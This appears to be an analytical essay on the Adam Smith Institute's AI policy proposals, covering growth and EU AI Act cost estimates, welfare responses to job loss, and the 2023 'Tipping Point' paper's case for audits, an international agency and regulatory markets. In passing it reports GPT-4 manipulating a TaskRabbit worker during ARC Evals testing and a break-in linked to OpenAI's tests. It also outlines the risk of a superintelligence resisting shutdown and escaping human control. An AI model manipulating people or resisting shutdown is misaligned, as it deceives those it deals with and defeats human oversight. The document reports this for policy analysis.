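Axiotes and Bolland give two figures for what safe, advanced AI could add to the world economy. Their conservative estimate is 7 per cent, from Goldman Sachs, and their optimistic one is growth of 30 per cent a year, from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

These figures measure different things. The cited Goldman Sachs article, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7%*, describes a one-off increase in the size of the economy. Spread over ten years, that increase would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. An economy growing by 30 per cent a year would be nearly fourteen times as large after a decade.

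Davidson also asked whether such growth was possible, and 30 per cent a year was his threshold for calling it "explosive", not his central forecast. Axiotes and Bolland nevertheless write in their summary that even AI short of superintelligence could produce 30 per cent growth. Growth that fast would almost certainly require AI to replace human labour across most of the economy. Susskind's objection is strongest in that situation, so anyone who promises such growth cannot also rely on the old pattern of new jobs replacing lost ones.

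Their most solid evidence is more modest. *Generative AI at Work* (2023), a working paper they cite, found that AI tools helped workers resolve 14 per cent more issues per hour on average. This effect was measured, but only in one kind of work, and it can't show what will happen to the whole economy.

### What the EU's AI Act costs

Axiotes and Bolland want Britain to regulate the riskiest AI but think the European Union has gone too far. They write that its AI Act will "supposedly" cost €31 billion over the next five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 per cent. They add that a small or medium-sized firm deploying a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Under the Act, high-risk systems include those that assess students or help to select job applicants.

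Benjamin Mueller announced these figures for the Center for Data Innovation in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that Tech Monitor calls pro-industry. Mueller published the underlying report, ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), three months after the European Commission proposed the law and three years before the EU published the final version. The five years in his estimate ended in 2025, so the phrase "the next five years" was out of date by 2023.

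CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study Mueller had used, called the €31 billion figure a gross exaggeration in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The study had put the cost of compliance at about 17 per cent of investment in an AI system, or roughly €30,000 a year for an average product, according to a summary by DataGuidance. Mueller had apparently applied the 17 per cent to all AI investment, but the main requirements cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10 per cent of the total. Many firms would also meet some of the requirements anyway, since customers want accurate products.

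Mueller defended his estimate when the Commission made similar criticisms. He told Tech Monitor that the 10 per cent assumption was arbitrary, that up to 35 per cent of the European economy was in sectors with high-risk uses, and that regulators could lengthen the list. He wrote in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". He was right about that, but even his own figure of 35 per cent doesn't support his total. If 35 per cent of AI investment were high-risk, his method would give about €11 billion over five years, and at 10 per cent it would give about €3 billion. His estimate of the fall in investment has the same problem, because he derived it from the compliance costs.

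The €400,000 is a worst case. CEPS had estimated that a firm would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up a quality management system, a formal set of procedures for checking its products, and another €71,400 a year to maintain it. The highest set-up estimate plus a year's maintenance comes to about €400,000. Only a firm with no such system would pay the full amount, and it would not pay the set-up cost again for its next product. The requirement applies to providers of high-risk AI, so a small clinic that only used the X-ray software would not need a system. Mueller still has a fair point about start-ups, because if established firms already have these systems, as the Commission argued, the cost falls hardest on new competitors.

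The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on the 27th, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The most expensive rules were therefore not in force during the five years covered by Mueller's forecast, although some firms may have spent money preparing for them.

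The delay also gives the Act's critics some support. European standards bodies twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that set out how firms can comply, and published the first, on quality management, only in October 2026. Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only gained time and left the overregulation in place.

Newer estimates are well below Mueller's prediction of €10.9 billion a year by 2025. Despite its title, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (March 2026) gives an estimate from the industry group DIGITALEUROPE that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. Correcting Mueller's method to count only high-risk systems gives between €1.1 billion and €3.8 billion, depending on whether they make up 10 or 35 per cent of all systems. DIGITALEUROPE's estimate is near the top of that range,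 which is consistent with a large share of systems being high-risk. The appliedAI Institute's study of German AI, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, also found that the Act reaches further than people often assume.

Besides compliance costs, Lawson worries about products that regulation stops companies from launching. A survey by ACT, a trade association, offers some evidence of this. Nearly 60 per cent of EU and UK developers reported launch delays, and over a third said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation. But the survey pools British and European developers and relies on their own accounts, so it can't isolate the effect of the AI Act.

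Official estimates of savings deserve the same suspicion. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) puts the savings from a wider package of digital reforms at up to €5 billion by 2029, but the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, called the package's estimates overly simplistic and one-sided. None of these figures includes the value of any harm the rules prevent, so they can't show whether the Act is worthwhile.

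### Helping those who lose their jobs

Besides expecting new jobs to appear, Lawson rejects a robot tax, which would charge firms for automating work, because officials could not sensibly define a robot. For example, he asks how much extra tax Apple should pay when AI improves an iPhone camera. He also argues that the tax would discourage productivity and drive firms abroad.

Instead, he would spend £1 billion of the roughly £175 billion welfare budget on trials of ways to get people back to work. The options include training vouchers, help with moving house, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a worse-paid job. This is one of his better proposals, since it costs under 1 per cent of the budget and would produce evidence that governments lack.

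For the worst case, Lawson favours a negative income tax, a payment to people whose income falls below a threshold. If the threshold were £12,000 and the rate 50 per cent, someone who earned £4,000 would receive half of the £8,000 gap, or £4,000. Earning another £1,000 would reduce the payment by only £500, so working more would always raise their total income. Lawson prefers this to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which he estimates would cost £670 billion a year at £850 a month. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a government could recover much of a basic income by taxing better-off people. Lawson himself calls the two basically the same policy.

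Either would be harder to fund in the scenario it is meant for, where AI moves income from workers to the owners of machines, because a tax on wages would raise less just as more people needed help. The government would then have to tax profits or wealth more heavily, and Lawson's objection that firms would move abroad would also apply to those taxes.

He would set up a commission to test the negative income tax only once data pointed towards extreme unemployment. Axiotes and Bolland would start trials before then, which is more sensible, since a government needs time to run a trial and learn from it. They suggest considering the full policy if unemployment reaches about 10 per cent, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Butler reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of 10 to 20 per cent unemployment within a few years, but doubts it will happen.

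## The 2023 paper on superintelligence and the Institute's effect on UK policy

Lawson wanted government to wait for a proven need before regulating AI. Three years later, in *Tipping Point*, Connor Axiotes and Eddie Bolland argued for acting sooner on the most powerful systems. The paper came out on 27 September 2023, about ten months after ChatGPT's release and five weeks before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

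### The public-good argument

Axiotes and Bolland think a superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies because it might have goals of its own. Almost any goal would be easier to achieve with more resources and no risk of being switched off, so the system might treat people as an obstacle. In their deliberately extreme example, an AI asked to make as many pins as possible turns the whole Earth into pins. The example presumably refers to the pin factory at the start of Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations*. They also point out that the engineers who build large language models don't understand the models' inner workings well. They count fewer than 300 people working directly on AI safety, compared with tens of thousands making AI more capable.

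Competition makes this worse, as Bolland had argued that spring in *AI has officially entered the zeitgeist*, an article for Comment Central. The first company or country to build such a system would gain enormously, so everyone is tempted to skimp on safety. Lawson had used foreign competition as a reason for Britain not to hold back, but Bolland saw it as a reason for countries to regulate together, since nobody would gain from a system that escaped human control, wherever it was built.

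The paper bases its case for state action on the economics of public goods. A public good benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so each person has a reason to let others pay, and markets supply too little of it. Street lamps are the paper's local example, and protection from existential risk is its global one. A company that spends heavily on safety gets only a small share of the benefit, and countries have the same problem. Britain has less than 1 per cent of the world's people, so if it counted only its own share of an evenly spread benefit, it would fund a safety measure only when the worldwide benefit was more than 100 times the cost.

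Free-market economists have long accepted public goods as an exception, and Smith thought the state should provide public works that would not repay any individual. Axiotes and Bolland could therefore ask for regulation without giving up the Institute's outlook. But the argument shows only that the market will supply too little protection, not that a particular regulator would supply more, and Lawson's doubts about how well officials understand technology still apply.

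The 2023 paper on superintelligence differs from Lawson mainly on timing. It expresses concern that governments are making policy "reactively rather than proactively" and calls for rules to be in place before anyone builds a superintelligence. This is close to the weak form of the precautionary principle.

### Reports, audits and inspectors

The paper recommends that developers report on their largest models at four stages. The schedule comes from a proposal that Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

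| Stage | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Before training | The computing power it expects to use, and the abilities it predicts from smaller models |
| During training | Large changes in computing power, and any alarming test results |
| Before release | The computing power it used, full test results, and plans for further training |
| After release | Newly discovered abilities, especially dangerous ones |

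A public register would also record incidents of harm or risk. These requirements need not delay anyone much, and they would give a regulator information before a disaster.

The mandatory audits would go further than the voluntary tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had already let ARC Evals, an outside group, run on their models. When ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4, the model manipulated a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into doing a task for it. But ARC Evals had an older version of the model and lacked some of the data it needed, so Axiotes and Bolland want auditors to have full access to the model and its training data. They also quote Beth Barnes of ARC Evals, who warned that using a model inside a lab could be almost as risky as releasing it to the public. The break-in at Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own tests, later confirmed her warning.

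The paper sets no threshold for the "largest" or "riskiest" training runs and doesn't specify what should happen when a model fails its audit. At one point it cites, with apparent approval, researchers who would require permission for some runs. Such a licence would be a much bigger burden than a report or an audit, and closer to the strong form of the precautionary principle.

Since one country can't provide a global public good alone, Axiotes and Bolland also want an International Agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would enforce monitoring and audits in member countries, set safety standards, support research and prepare for emergencies. They would invite rivals as well as allies, because nuclear inspection would have failed without Russia. The comparison works best for hardware, because inspectors can count advanced chips,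 but a finished model is a file that is far easier to copy and hide than uranium. They separately propose that the five recognised nuclear powers promise to keep AI away from their nuclear weapons.

Finally, the paper suggests "Great British AI Prizes" for progress on safety problems, such as how to stop models from making things up or keep them under human control. It says private donors could provide the first money. This is odd, because if safety research is a public good that private actors underfund, it is a strong candidate for public money.

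### A market in regulators

The paper's most distinctively free-market proposal is a regulatory market, in which government decides what regulation should achieve and private regulators compete to achieve it. There are four steps, which the X-ray software can illustrate:

1. Government defines the outcomes and technical standards it wants. For instance, it might set the largest acceptable share of missed tumours.
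2. Private organisations compete to design rules and checks that would achieve them. One might audit a sample of scans every month, while another might monitor the software continuously.
3. Government selects and accredits the best.
4. Government supervises the accredited regulators to make sure they serve the public and get results.

The idea comes from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) by Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, then a legal scholar at the University of Toronto. In their version, every company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch. They hope this would attract money and engineers to regulation, which governments struggle to do.

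The obvious objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Axiotes and Bolland don't discuss it, but Clark and Hadfield do, and describe two bad precedents. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated, and gave top ratings to mortgage securities that soon turned out to be junk. The American aviation regulator let Boeing staff do much of the safety certification of Boeing's own aircraft, and two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. An official inquiry had already found that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work, had reviewed the work of only nine in a year.

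Clark and Hadfield reply that in both cases the state failed to supervise. In their scheme, a regulator must be independent of the companies it oversees and would lose its licence if it missed the government's targets. They write in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that private regulators would therefore compete on cost and efficiency rather than quality, and might report rivals who cheated. They cite the Legal Services Act 2007 as a British precedent. The Act set up a board to approve and oversee the bodies that regulate lawyers, and the board can seek to cancel a regulator's authorisation.

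This is a good reply for the X-ray software, because hospitals can eventually count missed tumours and government can punish a regulator that allowed too many. It is much weaker for superintelligence, because nobody can measure how well a regulator prevents a catastrophe that has never happened, and revoking its licence after one would be useless. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, and Clark and Hadfield concede that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a type of AI.

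*Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, assumes that a government can make every AI company use a regulator before deploying an advanced system. Britain could enforce this for products sold in Britain, but the leading American laboratories could still build and use the same systems in the United States.

### What stayed the same

Axiotes and Bolland sound much more like the Institute's other writers on everything except the most dangerous systems. They estimate that nearly 99 per cent of AI models are harmless, and welcome the government's light rules for them. They oppose the EU's AI Act as too heavy, call Britain's 25 per cent corporation tax uncompetitive, and would build on about 1 per cent of the green belt, partly to give AI researchers somewhere affordable to live. They are also sceptical of the state building a superintelligence itself.

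They want the state to spend more than Lawson proposed. Their "British Compute Reserve" would buy computing power in bulk and resell it cheaply to public bodies, universities and charities, with AI safety research among the priorities. It would cost £1 billion over five years, 200 times the budget of Lawson's proposed Office, and could grow to £10 billion. Parts of the programme conflict. Lower taxes would attract AI companies, but some of them might join the race that the programme is meant to slow down.

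Matthew Lesh, a former head of research at the Institute, drew a different conclusion from the same free-market principles. In October 2023, after Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned that humanity could lose control of a superintelligence, Lesh responded for the Institute of Economic Affairs. He praised Sunak for not rushing to regulate, but warned that "precautionary overregulation" could make Britain an AI backwater. He said safety measures should tackle specific problems "as they arise". This is almost exactly Lawson's position, and it doesn't answer the central question of *Tipping Point*, because some problems might be impossible to fix once they arise.

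### What governments did

The White Paper of March 2023 was closer to Lawson and Lesh's views. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), Sunak's government told existing regulators to oversee AI wherever people used it, and thought it "premature" to write specific rules for the underlying models. The White Paper was milder than Lawson's plan because regulators kept their powers and no Act made permission the default.

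The same government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It was the first state body of its kind and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It tests leading models for dangerous abilities, which gives Britain something like the outside audits that Axiotes and Bolland wanted, but companies take part voluntarily. Oliver Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* compares it to a fire alarm in a building without sprinklers, because it can warn a developer about a risk but can't make the developer act.

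Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to close that gap with "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models, but no bill followed. Ritchie and colleagues suggest ministers may have feared losing American investment. In October 2024 the government instead opened a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up approvals for new technology. In January 2025 it accepted almost all of the 50 recommendations in its AI Opportunities Action Plan, most of them about building and using more AI. Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain would test AI "long before we regulate".

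That was not nearly permissive enough for the Adam Smith Institute's *If the UK wants AI Action*, a post written on the day the plan came out. It has six demands:

- Repeal the Online Safety Act.
- Protect online platforms and distributors of language models from liability, as Section 230 protects American websites.
- Repeal the Defamation Act's rules on taking down content.
- Give large tax breaks to people who work in AI or start AI companies.
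- Start building ten nuclear power stations.
- Clean up London.

The post claims that all this, including ten nuclear power stations, can be done "without spending a penny", which is hard to believe. Its complaint about expensive electricity is more persuasive, because data centres use a lot of it. The post does not mention audits or existential risk, although the Institute had published *Tipping Point* only sixteen months earlier.

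By late 2026 ministers were much more worried about AI but still had no law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to the AI Security Institute and to a bill to make regulation more favourable to growth, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That autumn Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law (*UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, 2026). A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by its owners, which is different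 from a ban.

In October the government moved closer to compulsory audits. It proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed what British law still lacked, including powers to access models, independent checks on safety claims, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop dangerous development. Axiotes and Bolland had asked for the first three in 2023.

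Burnham prefers an international route. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a global AI code, and on 30 November he urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This fits the public-good argument, though a code is much weaker than an agency with inspectors. In December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law because it might cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

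Reynolds has a point, since Britain is a small market that a company could skip. But having no law doesn't guarantee access either. Ritchie notes that the US government had already blocked non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release, and Britain had no say in the decision.

### Resemblance and influence

Several of these policies resemble proposals by the Institute's writers, but in most cases someone else had the idea first:

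| Policy | Similar proposal | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules through existing regulators, March 2023 | Lawson, 2020 | A House of Lords committee, 2018 |
| State testing of frontier models, November 2023 | Axiotes and Bolland, September 2023 | The government's own taskforce, already at work |
| Labour's promise of binding rules, 2024 | Axiotes and Bolland, September 2023 | OpenAI's Sam Altman, who asked the US Congress for licences and audits in May 2023 |
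| Regulatory Innovation Office, October 2024 | Lawson's Office, 2020 | Unclear |

*Tipping Point* can't have inspired the Bletchley summit, because Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, more than three months before the paper came out. Ritchie and colleagues trace the idea for the summit to the same Lords committee and to the heads of the leading AI companies, who urged it on Sunak. Much of *Tipping Point* also repeated earlier work. Its passage on public goods came from a chapter that the researchers Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord had written for the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report in 2014. If a minister used the public goods argument in 2024, it could have come from that report instead.

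There is little evidence that the Institute directly influenced AI policy. Convincing evidence would be something like a minister citing one of its papers, or an official recalling that one changed a decision. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2023), a peer used Adam Smith's pin factory to explain the benefits of automation, but he was citing the economist, not the Institute. Think tanks also persuade people in private, so the Institute may have had more effect than the public record suggests. The evidence is still much weaker than for the 1980s, when even outsiders credited the Institute with particular laws.

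If the Institute influenced UK policy, the Regulatory Innovation Office is the most likely example. Like the Office that Lawson proposed four years earlier, it exists to stop regulation from holding up new technology. But it works mainly by speeding up approvals and coordinating regulators, whereas Lawson wanted a watchdog that would search the law for barriers to AI. British governments had also been promising to cut red tape for years, as Lawson complained, so ministers probably didn't need his paper to give them the idea.
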